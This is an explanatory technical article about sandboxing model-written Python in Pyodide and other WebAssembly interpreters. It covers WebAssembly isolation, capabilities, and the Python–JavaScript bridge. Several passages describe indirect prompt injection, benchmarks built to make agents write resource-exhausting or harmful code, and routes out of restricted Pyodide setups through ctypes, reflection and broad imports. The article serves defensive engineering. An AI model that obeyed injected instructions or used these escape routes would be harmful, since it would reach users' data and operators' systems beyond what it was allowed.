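# Running Model-Written Python in Pyodide and Other WebAssembly Interpreters

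## Why model-written Python is run inside WebAssembly

Pyodide is a build of CPython, the standard Python interpreter, for WebAssembly. WebAssembly (Wasm) is a portable binary code format whose programs can access only their own memory and the functions that the surrounding program, the host, provides. All major web browsers support it, as do several engines that run without a browser. Developers of language-model applications use Pyodide and a few other WebAssembly Python interpreters to run short, unchecked programs that a model has just written.

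### What models use Python for

Developers first ran model-written Python to get arithmetic right. In 2022 language models could break a word problem into steps but often got the sums wrong, particularly with large numbers. *PAL* (2022), from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the company Inspired Cognition, had the model write the steps as a program and left the calculation to a Python interpreter. This fixes only arithmetic errors, because an interpreter also runs a wrongly formulated program, as *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. For example, the sample request in Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, the documentation for a feature of its Claude models, asks for the mean and standard deviation of the numbers from 1 to 10. Claude decides whether code would help, writes it, runs it and answers. It has to choose which formula to write, because the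 standard deviation is 2.87 if the ten numbers are the whole population and 3.03 if they are a sample.

Data analysis is the most common commercial use. Pigment, which sells business-planning software, had given its analysis agent a separate tool for each type of calculation. In *Sandboxing LLM-generated code execution*, Blondel, Busser and Loisel (2026) describe a prototype that let the model write Python instead. In one example, the model wrote a few lines using pandas, the usual Python library for tables, to sort a table of populations by country and year, pick out the three highest values and print their share of the total. The prototype convinced the team that the agent's next release needed code execution to be viable.

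A newer use of model-written Python is to combine several tool calls in one program. A tool is a function that the application offers to the model, such as searching a mailbox or updating a customer record. Ordinarily the model names one tool and its arguments, the application runs it, and the whole result is added to the text the model reads before its next step. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common way for applications to call outside tools) describes fetching a meeting transcript from Google Drive and attaching it to a record in the sales system Salesforce. With separate calls, the transcript passes through the model twice, which for a two-hour meeting could add 50,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. If the model instead writes a program that calls both tools, the program passes the transcript between them in a variable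 and the model never reads it. A program can also filter a 10,000-row spreadsheet and show the model only five rows.

Anthropic also gives an example in which the model looks up only the tool definitions it needs, which cuts token use from 150,000 to 2,000. This is a single example from a vendor, and the average saving could be much smaller. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) reports that CodeAct, an earlier system, beat separate tool calls on tasks that need several tools, mostly where calls run in parallel or use one another's results, though separate calls remain the dominant interface in deployed agents. A program that calls tools cannot be sealed off completely, because its requests have to leave the sandbox and the results have to come back in. In Anthropic's version, the program pauses at each tool call until the application supplies the result.

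### The threat model

The simplest design passes the model's text straight to Python's eval function on the application's server. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* starts from this design and its obvious defect, that the program can access whatever the application can.

Model-written Python may go wrong even when nobody intends harm, for example by overwriting the wrong file or never finishing. Simon Willison develops Datasette, a tool for exploring databases, and wants to run such code inside it. In *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM* (2026), he gives the example of a loop that keeps lengthening a string, which without limits could crash the application or the user's computer. The benchmark *Running in CIRCLE?* (2025) consists of prompts designed to lead a model to write code that exhausts processor time, memory or disk.

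Hostile code can also originate in a document. A model reads its instructions and its data as one stream of text, so a sentence planted in a web page or code repository can change the program it writes and harm a user who asked an innocent question. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* ranks it as the primary threat to coding agents, which run commands with the user's permissions.

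On a shared service, the user may be the attacker and ask for a harmful program, which puts the operator and the other customers at risk. The distinction matters because moving execution into the user's browser protects the server from a hostile user, but an injected program still runs next to whatever the victim has open in that page.

Relying on the model to refuse, or inspecting its code before running it, is simpler than containment but does not give enough protection. Ba, Li and Li (2026), in *CIBER*, attacked two code-interpreter agents with six underlying models, and found that agents with robust defences against explicit threats failed catastrophically when the danger was implicit. Blondel and colleagues inspected code in their prototype, using text patterns to reject import statements. The patterns could not detect indirect access. For example, pandas, which the analysis needed,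 loads Python's operating-system module, so a program may be able to reach that module without importing it. The team kept the check as a quick first filter but stopped relying on it for security. NVIDIA's red team likewise concluded that only containment scales, after reviewing an internal analytics tool that turned questions into Python.

A sandbox has to restrict more than file access. The restrictions Blondel and colleagues put on their production system, which uses containers rather than WebAssembly, are a convenient checklist for any sandbox.

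| What to protect | What uncontained code could do | Pigment's restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Read private documents, overwrite data | Read-only root file system; temporary RAM disks that disappear after the run |
| Network | Send data out, call internal services | No access to the internet or the internal network |
| Credentials | Use the application's keys and passwords | No credentials inside the sandbox |
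| Other users' sessions | Read or alter what another user's program left behind | A new sandbox for every execution; no traffic between sandboxes |
| Memory and processor time | Slow down or crash the service | Fixed limits on both |

### How WebAssembly isolates a program

A compiler normally turns C source code into instructions for one type of processor, but it can instead produce a WebAssembly file called a module. An engine, which may be part of a browser or a separate program, checks the module, translates it into instructions for the machine it is running on, and runs it. The core specification from W3C (2026), the consortium that standardises web technology, defines what a module may contain and what each instruction does.

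A module keeps its data in linear memory, a single block of bytes numbered from zero. The block grows in pages of 64 KiB, or 65,536 bytes. A module with two pages can use addresses 0 to 131,071. If it tries to read address 131,072, it causes a trap, which means the engine stops the module and reports an error to the host. Every address is a position in this block, so no address can refer to the host's memory or to the memory of another module that the host has kept separate. The record of which function called which, a common target of attacks on C programs, is stored outside linear memory, where the module cannot overwrite it.

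A WebAssembly module cannot access the operating system directly, because WebAssembly has no instruction for opening a file, sending a packet or reading the clock. Without this restriction, isolating the module's memory would do little good. A module declares the functions it needs from outside, called imports, and the functions it offers to the host, called exports. The host supplies the imports before the module starts, and the module can reach nothing else outside itself. W3C describes this as "no ambient access to the computing environment".

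A module with no imports might export a single function that takes a number n and returns the nth prime. If the host calls it with 1,000,000, it gets back 15,485,863. The module cannot print, save or send that number itself, so the host decides what to do with it. The module can still run forever, because the import rule limits what it can access, not how much computing it does. The host has to cap processor time and memory growth separately, and Willison lists both caps among the requirements for a usable sandbox.

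WebAssembly also becomes machine code on shared hardware, so W3C warns of side-channel attacks, in which a program infers secrets from effects such as timing, and leaves the countermeasures to the host. Compiling a program to WebAssembly does not remove its bugs either. Harnes and Morrison (2024) report in *SoK*, a survey of WebAssembly analysis, that two-thirds of WebAssembly binaries come from languages such as C and C++ that do not prevent memory errors. WebAssembly's *Security* page explains that the engine checks bounds for the memory as a whole, so one object can overflow into its neighbour. CPython is a large C program, and a flaw in it could let a Python script corrupt the interpreter. The damage stays inside linear memory if the engine is sound, but a corrupted interpreter can still call every function the host has supplied. Restricting those functions, which are the module's imports,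 is therefore a more dependable way to enforce a security rule than adding checks inside the interpreter.

### Capabilities and ambient authority

Security researchers have long called these two ways of granting access capabilities and ambient authority. A capability is a reference that names a resource and carries the right to use it, so code has only the authority it was given. Ambient authority is authority that code has because of where it runs. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, define it as authority "exercised, but not selected, by its user", and give the Unix function for opening files as an example. The caller presents no credentials, and the request succeeds or fails depending on the account the program runs under.

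Suppose a model writes a script to add up a column in sales.csv. In ordinary Python, the script can open the file by name because the process runs with the user's permissions. The same line with a different file name would open the user's private keys. Under a capability system, the host opens sales.csv and gives the script a read-only handle to that one file. The script can't open the keys because it has no handle to them, and a file name alone isn't enough to open a file.

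An imported WebAssembly function is a capability in this sense, and it can be narrow or wide. A function that reads the next line of sales.csv is narrow, while a single import that reads any given path with the host's full permissions is enough to restore ambient authority. Pigment faced the same choice when customers wanted to analyse hundreds of thousands of rows from cloud storage. To fetch the rows itself, the sandbox would have needed internet access and storage keys. Instead, the trusted service outside the sandbox downloaded the rows and passed them in, which took less than a second for 990,000 rows.

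### Why the whole interpreter goes inside

A developer can isolate a C program by compiling it to WebAssembly in advance, but model-written Python arrives as text while the application is running, and it can build and execute new code through eval. Willison explains that the sandbox must therefore contain a complete Python interpreter. The WebAssembly module is the interpreter, and the host copies the model's script into linear memory as data for the interpreter to read.

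An interpreter loads its standard library from files, prints output and reads the time, so it needs many more imported functions than the prime-number module did. Some of these can be imitations, such as a file system that exists only in memory, while others give access to the real machine. How much a Python program can affect the outside world depends on how each host implements those functions.

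In a browser, the page loads Pyodide and runs the program on the user's machine, under the restrictions that keep any web page from accessing local files. Deno, a JavaScript runtime for use outside the browser, denies file, network and process access unless a start-up flag grants it. A developer can run Pyodide inside Deno and use those permissions as an outer layer of protection. A standalone engine such as Wasmtime uses no JavaScript and runs other builds of Python, which get their system functions through the WASI standard.

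Containers and virtual machines isolate code at the level of the operating system. A container is a group of ordinary processes with a restricted view of the machine, and its programs call the same kernel, the core of the operating system, as everything else on the machine. One flaw in that kernel can be enough for an escape, as *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) notes. gVisor puts a second kernel, itself an ordinary program, between the container and the host kernel, while a virtual machine has its own kernel. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) ran the same short pandas workload in five products and counted the different system calls that each product's runtime made to the host kernel, a rough guide to the attack surface. The container made 62, gVisor 41, and three lightweight virtual machines between 8 and 25. A WebAssembly module makes no system calls directly.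 It calls its imports, and the host makes whatever system calls those require. A developer can therefore add the sandbox to an application as a library, or run it in a browser tab, without starting a second operating system. However, packages that contain compiled code need a separate build for WebAssembly, whereas a container or virtual machine runs ordinary Linux Python with its usual packages. NVIDIA also objects that virtual machines take a lot of engineering work. That may be true, but the objection is less persuasive against containers, since Blondel and colleagues took theirs, with gVisor, from prototype to production in a few weeks. An operator can also run the WebAssembly host inside a container, so that an attacker who exploits a fault in the engine, or an import that grants too much access, is still confined to the container.

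## How Pyodide runs a program

Michael Droettboom created Pyodide at Mozilla in 2018 as part of Iodide, an experimental notebook for scientific computing that ran in a web page. Work on Iodide has since stopped, but Pyodide continues as an independent open-source project. Its main additions to CPython are JavaScript code that starts and controls the interpreter, a bridge between Python and JavaScript, and tools for building and installing packages.

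Pyodide 314.0.0 came out on 9 June 2026, according to Snyk, a security company. The 314 stands for Python 3.14. The *Changelog* for JupyterLite, a browser notebook built on Pyodide, lists a later update to 314.0.6. Python's release notes date version 3.15 to 9 October 2026. A model-written script that uses a feature new in 3.15, such as the built-in type frozendict, fails in the 314 series.

Pyodide relies on Emscripten, a compiler that turns C programs such as CPython into WebAssembly and supporting JavaScript. In a talk reported in the Python Software Foundation's *The Python Language Summit 2025* (2025), Pyodide maintainer Hood Chatham called Emscripten a "weird platform" but said it "can run an amazing amount of software without modification". CPython's steering council approved Emscripten as a Tier 3 platform in October 2024, starting with Python 3.14. Tier 3 is the lowest level of official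 support, and faults on Tier 3 platforms do not delay Python releases. Emscripten had the same status from Python 3.11 until Python 3.13 withdrew it.

*PEP 776* (Chatham, 2025), which describes this support, distinguishes Pyodide from the plain interpreter that anyone can build from CPython's source. The plain build has no bridge to JavaScript and no support for packages. The maintainers want to move most of Pyodide's additions into CPython, according to the abstract of a conference talk, *Python Everywhere* (EuroPython, 2026). The abstract also lists safe code execution for AI as one of Pyodide's uses.

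### Starting the interpreter

Suppose a user uploads a file called sales.csv to a web page and asks for total sales by region. The file has three rows: north 120, south 80 and north 30. The model writes this script:

```python
import pandas as pd

df = pd.read_csv("/sales.csv")
print(len(df), "rows")
df.groupby("region")["amount"].sum()
```

The page can run it with a few lines of JavaScript:

```javascript
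const output = [];
const pyodide = await loadPyodide({ stdout: (line) => output.push(line) });
pyodide.FS.writeFile("/sales.csv", csvBytes);
await pyodide.loadPackagesFromImports(script);
const result = await pyodide.runPythonAsync(script);
```

The first call, loadPyodide, loads and starts the Python interpreter. An Emscripten program consists of a .wasm file, which contains the compiled C code (here the Python interpreter), and a JavaScript file, which contains the start-up code and the functions that the interpreter imports. The JavaScript sets up an emulated file system, fetches the .wasm file and has the browser's engine compile it to machine code. The engine then creates an instance of the module, with its own linear memory and each import connected to a JavaScript function. Finally, the JavaScript calls main, the function where C programs begin, to initialise CPython.

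CPython cannot finish initialising without its standard library, most of which consists of ordinary Python files. Python can unpack many archive formats, but the code for doing so is mostly in the library that still has to be unpacked. Pyodide avoids this problem with zipimport, a module that imports code directly from a zip file and whose compiled form is built into the interpreter. Pyodide places the whole library in the emulated file system as one zip file. Chatham explains that leaving the zip uncompressed lets the web server and browser compress it for the download with their own faster methods. The arrangement uses more memory than some alternatives and breaks parts of Python's inspect module, which looks up source code.

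When loadPyodide finishes, the interpreter stays in memory and waits for calls from the page. It has not yet seen the model's script.

### Loading pandas and the file

At this point only the standard library is available, as Pyodide's *Loading packages* explains, so the script's first line would fail. The function loadPackagesFromImports scans the script for import statements without running it, and loads any imported packages that are in Pyodide's own collection. Here it loads pandas, along with NumPy and the other packages that pandas requires. The scan can miss a module if the script builds the module's name while running, because the name doesn't appear in an import statement.

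Pyodide installs each package by downloading a wheel, the standard installation file for Python packages, and unpacking it into the folder where Python looks for installed packages. If the wheel contains compiled code, Pyodide also loads that code into the running interpreter. The browser version repeats the installation every time the interpreter starts because the folder exists only in memory.

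A script can install packages from outside the collection with micropip, Pyodide's installer, which also accepts wheels from PyPI, Python's public package index, or from another web address. In *Publishing WASM wheels to PyPI for use with Pyodide*, Willison (2026) packaged a small programming language written in C++, published it on PyPI and installed it with micropip in a running interpreter. An application that uses only loadPackagesFromImports has tighter control over what it loads, because Pyodide's maintainers have reviewed the packages in their collection, while anyone can publish on PyPI.

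When the user selects the data file for upload, the browser gives the page the file's contents, and the page writes them to /sales.csv in the emulated file system. The script can open this path as if it were on a disk. Because /sales.csv is a copy, overwriting or deleting it doesn't affect the user's original.

### Running the script and returning the result

The last call, runPythonAsync, passes the script to the interpreter, which compiles it to Python bytecode and executes it. The script prints "3 rows", and Pyodide passes that line to the function the page supplied as stdout. Without such a function, printed text in a browser goes to the developer console, where the application does not normally collect it.

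The script's final line calculates the totals but neither prints nor stores them. Pyodide treats it as Python's interactive prompt would and returns the value of the last expression. It converts simple values such as numbers and strings into their JavaScript equivalents. A pandas result has no equivalent, so the page receives a JavaScript object that refers to the Python one. The page can call toString on that object to get the text that Python itself would print:

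```
region
north    150
south     80
Name: amount, dtype: int64
```

The application can now add both the printed line and this text to the model's next input. If the script had ended with an assignment, such as `totals = df.groupby("region")["amount"].sum()`, it would have run correctly but returned nothing. An application therefore needs to tell the model to print its results or end with an expression.

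If the model instead misspells the column as "Region", pandas raises a KeyError. Pyodide turns this into a JavaScript error that includes the Python traceback, the list of calls that led to the failure. According to Pyodide's *Change Log*, since version 0.24 the page can give the script a file name so that the traceback can quote the faulty line. Seeing that line helps a model correct its program. Output printed before the failure has already reached the page, and the interpreter is still usable.

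A failure inside the interpreter is more serious, because CPython may stop halfway through changing its own data. This can happen if the WebAssembly code traps or a JavaScript error passes through it uncaught. Pyodide has no operating system to shut it down after a crash, so it puts a JavaScript error handler around every call into WebAssembly. It also puts one around each call out of WebAssembly that can fail, and turns the errors caught there into ordinary Python exceptions. If an unexpected error reaches the handler around a call into WebAssembly, Pyodide prints what information it can and disables the interpreter, so that later calls fail instead of using corrupted data. The application then has to start a new interpreter and reload its files and packages.

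### What Emscripten supplies in place of an operating system

On Linux, when read_csv opens a file, the request passes from pandas to CPython, then to the C library, which makes a system call to the kernel. Emscripten includes a lightly modified version of musl, a C library used on Linux, and replaces the system calls with imported JavaScript functions. One of these looks up /sales.csv in the emulated file system and returns a number that identifies the open file. Another copies the requested bytes into linear memory, where CPython can read them. CPython needed few changes because its calls to the C library work much as they do on Linux.

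The emulation includes the special files that Unix programs use. Emscripten's *File System API* mentions /dev/null, which discards whatever a program writes to it, and /dev/random, a source of random numbers. Python gets the time from JavaScript's clock functions. The host can also control what happens when a script tries to read keyboard input. Pyodide's *Redirecting standard streams* describes a setting that makes every such attempt fail with an error, which suits an agent because nobody is there to type.

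Emscripten's default file system, MEMFS, holds files in memory and loses them when the page reloads. The host can also mount other storage, which means attaching it to a folder. Pyodide's *Dealing with the file system* describes several options. IDBFS keeps files in the browser's database so that they survive a reload, and NODEFS connects a folder to the disk when Pyodide runs under Node.js, a JavaScript runtime used outside the browser. In Chrome and Edge, a page can also mount a folder from the user's disk after the user chooses it and grants permission. The script's changes to that folder reach the disk only when the page calls a synchronising function, so the application can check them first.

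Pyodide's command-line version, which developers use to test packages, mounts the entire host file system before it starts Python, so a model-written script run that way could read any file that the user's account can read. In a browser, the bridge gives Python access to the page's JavaScript functions. Chatham's claim that Emscripten provides a secure way to execute untrusted Python code is reasonable for the plain build with files held only in memory, but not for every way of running Pyodide.

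### What is missing or different

Most of CPython's test suite passes on Pyodide, according to documentation from Cloudflare, which offers Pyodide on its servers. The failures are mostly in features that depend on an operating system. Pyodide omits some of the affected modules, while others import normally and fail only when a script uses them, so a successful import does not show that a feature works.

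| What the script tries to do | What happens in Pyodide in a browser |
|---|---|
| Start another program with subprocess | Fails, because there are no processes to start |
| Use threading or multiprocessing | The import works, but new threads and processes do not start |
| Open a raw network connection with socket | The import works, but the connection fails |
| Fetch a web page with requests | Works through the browser, under the browser's rules |
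| Set memory or processor limits with resource | The import fails, because Pyodide omits the module |
| Create a virtual environment or a desktop window | The import fails, because Pyodide omits venv and tkinter |

Models are trained on Python written for ordinary computers, so they may well use some of these features. For example, they often try to install a missing package by running pip as a separate process. The application can prevent wasted attempts by describing the differences in its instructions to the model.

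The browser makes web requests on Python's behalf and applies the same rules as for any JavaScript on the page. It blocks a script from reading a response from another site unless that site's server permits it, and the script has little or no control over certificates, timeouts or proxies. A script that downloads public data on a laptop may therefore fail in Pyodide. The cross-site rule mainly controls who can read the response, so it does not reliably stop a script from sending data out.

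The lack of threads was partly a choice. Emscripten can compile programs with threads, but the website must then send special headers. According to Chatham, by sending them the site accepts the possibility of leaks like those of Spectre, a side-channel attack on processors. Combining threads with loading compiled code at run time is also experimental and may cause crashes. Pyodide needs to load code this way for packages such as NumPy, so its maintainers settled on a build without threads.

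Stopping a runaway script is harder too, because WebAssembly has no equivalent of the signal that Ctrl-C sends to a process on Linux. If Pyodide runs on the page's main thread, a script with an endless loop freezes the page, including any stop button. Developers can instead run Pyodide in a web worker, which is a background browser thread. With the special headers, the page and the worker can share a small area of memory outside the interpreter's linear memory. The page writes a stop request there, and CPython looks for it on every fiftieth regular check for pending events. These checks happen only while CPython is executing Python bytecode, so a long calculation in NumPy's compiled code delays the response. Python code can also catch the resulting exception and keep running. For code that may be hostile, the page should be prepared to shut down the whole worker, which also destroys the interpreter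 and its data.

### Waiting for JavaScript

When an ordinary Python script calls a function that downloads a file, the call blocks, so nothing else in that thread runs until the file arrives. In browser JavaScript, a download function immediately returns a promise, an object that will later hold the result, and the browser's event loop runs other tasks in the meantime. If Python waited in a loop for the promise to finish, the event loop couldn't run and the result would never arrive.

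One solution is to use Python's asynchronous code. A Python function can use await to pause until a result is ready, and Pyodide supplies an event loop that hands the scheduling to JavaScript's. Code run with runPythonAsync can also use await outside any function, which normal Python files do not allow. However, Python cannot start or stop the browser's event loop. Chatham gives this as the reason that asyncio.run, the usual way to start asynchronous code in Python, does not work.

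Libraries written to block are still a problem. Suppose a charting library calls an ordinary function load_map, which calls another function that needs a download. To await the download, a developer would have to rewrite every function in that chain of calls as asynchronous. Stack switching avoids this rewrite. *Introducing the WebAssembly JavaScript Promise Integration API*, from the developers of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, describes the browser feature behind it. When WebAssembly code calls a JavaScript function that returns a promise, the engine can set aside the WebAssembly call stack, the record of unfinished function calls, and let the event loop continue. Once the promise has a result, the engine restores the stack and the call returns as if it had blocked. A script in Pyodide can use this feature through the function run_sync.

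Stack switching cannot suspend JavaScript calls, so if Python calls JavaScript that calls back into Python, the inner Python code cannot pause this way. CPython itself used to put JavaScript calls on the stack because many compiled packages contain C functions that take fewer arguments than the interpreter passes to them. Most processors ignore the extra arguments, but WebAssembly traps, so CPython sent such calls through JavaScript, which also ignores them. Newer versions use a WebAssembly instruction to check the function's type, then pass the right number of arguments directly.

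Pyodide added experimental support for stack switching in January 2024. Chrome and Edge have supported the underlying feature since May 2025, according to Web Platform DX's *JavaScript promise integration (WebAssembly)*, which listed no support in Firefox or Safari. Firefox's developers intended to turn it on by default in version 153, according to OpenReplay, a software company. An application that has to work in every browser should check for the feature before calling run_sync.

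### What remains between runs

After the sales script finishes, its variables stay in the interpreter's global namespace, the table of names that Python code can use. If the user asks for the average of the sales above 50, the model can write a single line:

```python
df[df["amount"] > 50].groupby("region")["amount"].mean()
```

The script does not import pandas or read the file again, because both pandas and df are still in memory. This suits an agent that works in steps, looking at each result before deciding what to do next. A file created in one step, such as a cleaned table, is also available in the next.

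Persistent state can also cause errors that are hard to notice. If the model had written `df = df[df["amount"] > 50]` in the second step, a later request for total sales would give 200 instead of 230. A script that fails halfway may leave some variables changed and others not. An application that restarts the interpreter after a crash needs to tell the model, which might otherwise refer to variables that no longer exist.

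When two users share an interpreter, the same persistence becomes a security problem. The second user's script can list the global variables and read the first user's sales table, or open /sales.csv. A hostile script could also alter a function inside pandas to save a copy of later scripts' data. WebAssembly doesn't prevent this, because both scripts run in the same module and share its linear memory. Giving each user a separate namespace hides the variables but not the files or the loaded packages, and Python can't reliably isolate pieces of code from each other within one interpreter.

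It is safer to give each user a separate interpreter. Starting an Emscripten program creates an independent copy with its own linear memory, so one user's Python objects are outside the other's address space. The copies should also run in separate JavaScript environments, since two interpreters in the same one could still affect each other through the bridge. Creating a new sandbox for every execution, as Pigment does, prevents data from carrying over even between one user's own requests, but makes it less convenient to work in steps. Many applications could reasonably keep one interpreter for a whole conversation and then discard it.

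## The bridge between Python and JavaScript

In Pyodide, Python and JavaScript can use each other's objects. The bridge between them is a foreign-function interface, which lets code in one language call functions written in another. *PEP 818* (Chatham, 2025) compares this interface with Python's os module. On Linux, all input and output goes through the C library, and os gives Python programs access to that library's functions. In a browser, a program has to go through JavaScript to draw on the screen, respond to a click or query a database, so Python needs access to JavaScript instead.

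PEP 818 proposes adding the core of the bridge to CPython 3.16, and was still a draft as of its September 2026 revision. One motive is to avoid duplicated work. Emscripten-forge, a separate collection of packages for Emscripten, had to write its own version of the bridge, which is slower and has small incompatibilities. The proposal would rename some of the modules, but this section uses Pyodide's names.

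### Importing JavaScript objects

A Python script accesses JavaScript by importing a module called `js`. This module represents the global scope, the set of names that all JavaScript code in the same environment can use. In a web page, the line `js.document.title = "Sales report"` changes the title on the browser tab. Pyodide's *Python API* lists a second JavaScript module that scripts can import by default. It represents Pyodide's own JavaScript interface, the object the page uses to load packages and run scripts. Pyodide also documents a Python function that runs a string of JavaScript.

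The contents of `js` depend on the runtime. A web page has a `document` object but a web worker doesn't, and Node.js has objects that no browser provides. Python code can also assign to `js`. For example, `js.x = 2` creates a JavaScript global variable that the page's own code can read. The page's JavaScript can also read, set or delete any Python global variable and import any Python module.

### What Pyodide copies and what it shares

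When a value crosses the bridge, Pyodide either converts it, which makes a copy in the other language, or creates a proxy, an object that forwards each operation to the original. According to Pyodide's *Type translations* guide, a JsProxy lets Python code use a JavaScript object, and a PyProxy lets JavaScript code use a Python object.

| Python value | What JavaScript receives |
|---|---|
| String or Boolean | A copy |
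| Float, or integer below about 2^53 | A copy, as a JavaScript number |
| Larger integer | A copy, as a BigInt, JavaScript's type for large integers |
| None | undefined, JavaScript's marker for a missing value |
| List, dictionary, tuple, bytes, function or pandas table | A PyProxy that refers to the original |

Pyodide never automatically copies a value that can change. It passes a proxy instead, so a JavaScript function that sorts a list in place sorts the script's own list rather than a copy. Pyodide also uses proxies for tuples and bytes objects. These cannot change, but JavaScript has no equivalent for them, so a converted tuple would come back to Python as a different type.

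Simple values can still change type when they pass between Python and JavaScript. JavaScript's ordinary number type does not distinguish integers from floats, so Pyodide turns a whole number into a Python integer. The float 3.0, sent to JavaScript and back, returns as the integer 3. JavaScript also distinguishes null from undefined. According to PyScript, a framework for running Python in web pages, both became None until Pyodide 0.28 introduced a separate Python value for null. The difference matters when a program saves data as JSON, which keeps null fields but drops undefined ones.

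A proxy is efficient if code in the other language uses only a few items from a large object, but each access is slower than on a native object. A Python script that will read the whole object can convert it first with to_py, and JavaScript code can do the same with toJs. Each language then has its own copy, so changes to one no longer affect the other. Some conversions fail. For example, a JavaScript map can have true and 1 as separate keys, but Python treats them as equal, so Pyodide raises an error instead of losing an entry.

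JavaScript can work on a large NumPy array in place, without copying it, because the array is in linear memory, which the JavaScript host can read and write. The guide recommends this over toJs for a 1920 by 1080 image with four values per pixel, where toJs would be extremely slow. A JavaScript array is outside linear memory, so Pyodide has to copy its data in before Python can use it as an array. WebAssembly's memory isolation therefore protects the host from the interpreter but not the reverse, and JavaScript can even change an array that Python has marked as read-only.

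Proxies also affect how long objects stay in memory. Python and JavaScript each have a garbage collector, which frees objects that the program no longer uses, but neither collector can follow references through the other language. A PyProxy keeps its Python object in memory until JavaScript code calls the proxy's destroy method. A page that receives a pandas result as a PyProxy should call destroy once it has read the text.

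When Python calls a JavaScript function, Pyodide destroys the temporary proxies for the arguments as soon as the function returns. If the function returns a promise, Pyodide waits for the promise to finish. Chatham tested this rule with a program that repeatedly passes a 4 MB image from Python to JavaScript. Memory use stayed at 57 MB. When the program relied on JavaScript's garbage collector instead, memory grew to the 4 GB maximum over several minutes and the program failed. The disadvantage is that a JavaScript function must copy an argument's proxy to keep it for later, because the original stops working when the call ends.

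### Exposing a single function

The host can also give Python a JavaScript module of its own. Suppose an online shop has an assistant that answers questions about the cost of an order. The host has the price list and wants model-written code to be able to look up one price at a time:

```javascript
const prices = new Map([["A1", 3.5], ["B2", 12]]);

pyodide.registerJsModule("shop", {
  get_price: (code) => prices.get(code),
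});
```

A customer asks what four units of A1 and two of B2 would cost, and the model writes:

```python
from shop import get_price

order = {"A1": 4, "B2": 2}
sum(get_price(code) * n for code, n in order.items())
```

The import gives the script a JsProxy for the function. When the script calls it with "A1", Pyodide copies that string into JavaScript, the function runs outside the WebAssembly module, and Pyodide copies the answer, 3.5, back into Python. The page receives the total, 4 × 3.5 + 2 × 12 = 38, as a JavaScript number. If the customer asks about a product that isn't on the list, the function returns undefined and the script gets None. The multiplication then fails with an error that doesn't identify the missing product. Throwing an error from the function would be better, because Pyodide would turn it into a Python exception with a message the model can use.

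The host put the function in the module but not the price list. If it had included the list, the script would have received a proxy for it, and `prices["A1"] = 0` would have changed the host's own copy. The function gives the script much less access, but it is only as safe as its code. Pydantic, a software company, makes this point with a similar price lookup in the *Security Model* for Monty, its small Python interpreter for model-written code. The document warns that a host function that fetches any web address it receives gives the script unrestricted network access, however strict the interpreter is. The function therefore has to check its arguments.

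Monty and Pyodide differ in how much access a script gets when the host exposes an object. In Monty, the host lists the attributes and methods that a script may use, and the lists are empty by default. For example, the host can let a script see an account's balance and call its withdraw method, but not its close method. If a method returns another object, the call fails unless the host has decided how to expose that object too. Pyodide creates proxies automatically, and a JsProxy gives access to all of an object's attributes, including those inherited from JavaScript's built-in types. A script may therefore be able to use an exposed object to reach others that the host did not intend to expose.

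Adding the shop module does not remove js, so the script can still import the global scope. Pyodide's *JavaScript API* describes a start-up option called jsglobals, which replaces the global scope with an object that the host chooses. The host can leave out the page's document and the functions for making web requests, for example. It may have to include a few functions that Python code relies on, such as the JavaScript timer function that the event loop in PEP 818 uses to schedule its tasks.

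### What a script can do by default

Without these restrictions, a script in Pyodide has ambient authority, meaning it can do anything that the surrounding JavaScript can do. Pydantic gave this as a reason for retiring its own Pyodide tool, in a notice reproduced on Glama's directory page *MCP Run Python*. According to the notice, Python code can read or write any file the JavaScript runtime can access, and can alter the runtime so that later scripts behave differently. Pydantic does not regard this as a fault in Pyodide or Deno, because their developers did not design them as sandboxes for untrusted code.

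WebAssembly's memory isolation still works here, because the script acts through an imported function and never reads outside linear memory. But an import that can run any JavaScript is about as broad as an import can be, so carefully restricting the module's other imports has little benefit.

How much damage a script can do depends on the host. In a browser, according to PyScript, Python can use all the standard functions that the browser offers to web pages. A script planted by an attacker could read the rest of the page and send requests to the website as the logged-in user, but the browser would still block its access to the user's files. On Node.js, JavaScript normally has all the permissions of the account it runs under, and so does the Python code. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24002* (2026), the public record of a flaw in the spreadsheet program Grist, states that Pyodide on Node.js "does not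 have a useful sandbox barrier". Under Deno, the script's permissions depend on the start-up flags.

The security section of PEP 818 is a single sentence, which describes Pyodide's platform as "one of the few fully sandboxed platforms that Python can run on". This is a fair description of a browser, but the browser sandboxes the page as a whole. It protects the user's computer from the page's JavaScript and Python code without protecting the JavaScript from the Python. An application needs that protection if it runs a model's code next to a customer's private data.

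### ctypes, a second route to the host

Even with the js module restricted, a script can reach JavaScript through ctypes, the foreign-function interface in Python's standard library, which lets scripts call compiled C functions by name. Yurchak (2021) announced support for ctypes in Pyodide 0.18.0. In Pyodide, a script can use ctypes to call functions built into the WebAssembly program, including some that Emscripten provides so that C code can run JavaScript.

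In *Sandcastles, Not Sandboxes*, Tokarev and Pearl (2026) examined seven products that used Pyodide and tried to restrict Python code by blocking certain modules or functions. In all seven, ctypes was available and gave Python code a way into the surrounding runtime. At least two also used jsglobals to limit what the js module contained. This restricted direct use of the bridge but had no effect on ctypes, which does not go through the js module. Pydantic's *Comparison to Alternatives* notes that ctypes cannot be imported in the WASI build of CPython, so that build does not have this problem.

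### Why hiding names is not a boundary

The obvious repair, adding ctypes to the list of forbidden modules, is a kind of protection that Python developers had tried long before Pyodide existed. *The pysandbox project is broken* (Stinner, 2013) describes three years of work on pysandbox, which ran trusted and untrusted code in the same Python interpreter and hid anything the untrusted code might misuse. Stinner eventually concluded that the design itself was wrong.

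The main difficulty is that Python is reflective: a program can inspect its own parts while it runs. An object gives access to its class, a class to related classes, and a function to the names available where it was defined. Blocking an import statement removes one way of getting a module, but other objects in the interpreter may still refer to that module or to the code that performs imports. Tokarev and Pearl point out that these references change with the version of Python or Pyodide and with the modules already loaded. A blocklist that is complete today may miss a route after an upgrade.

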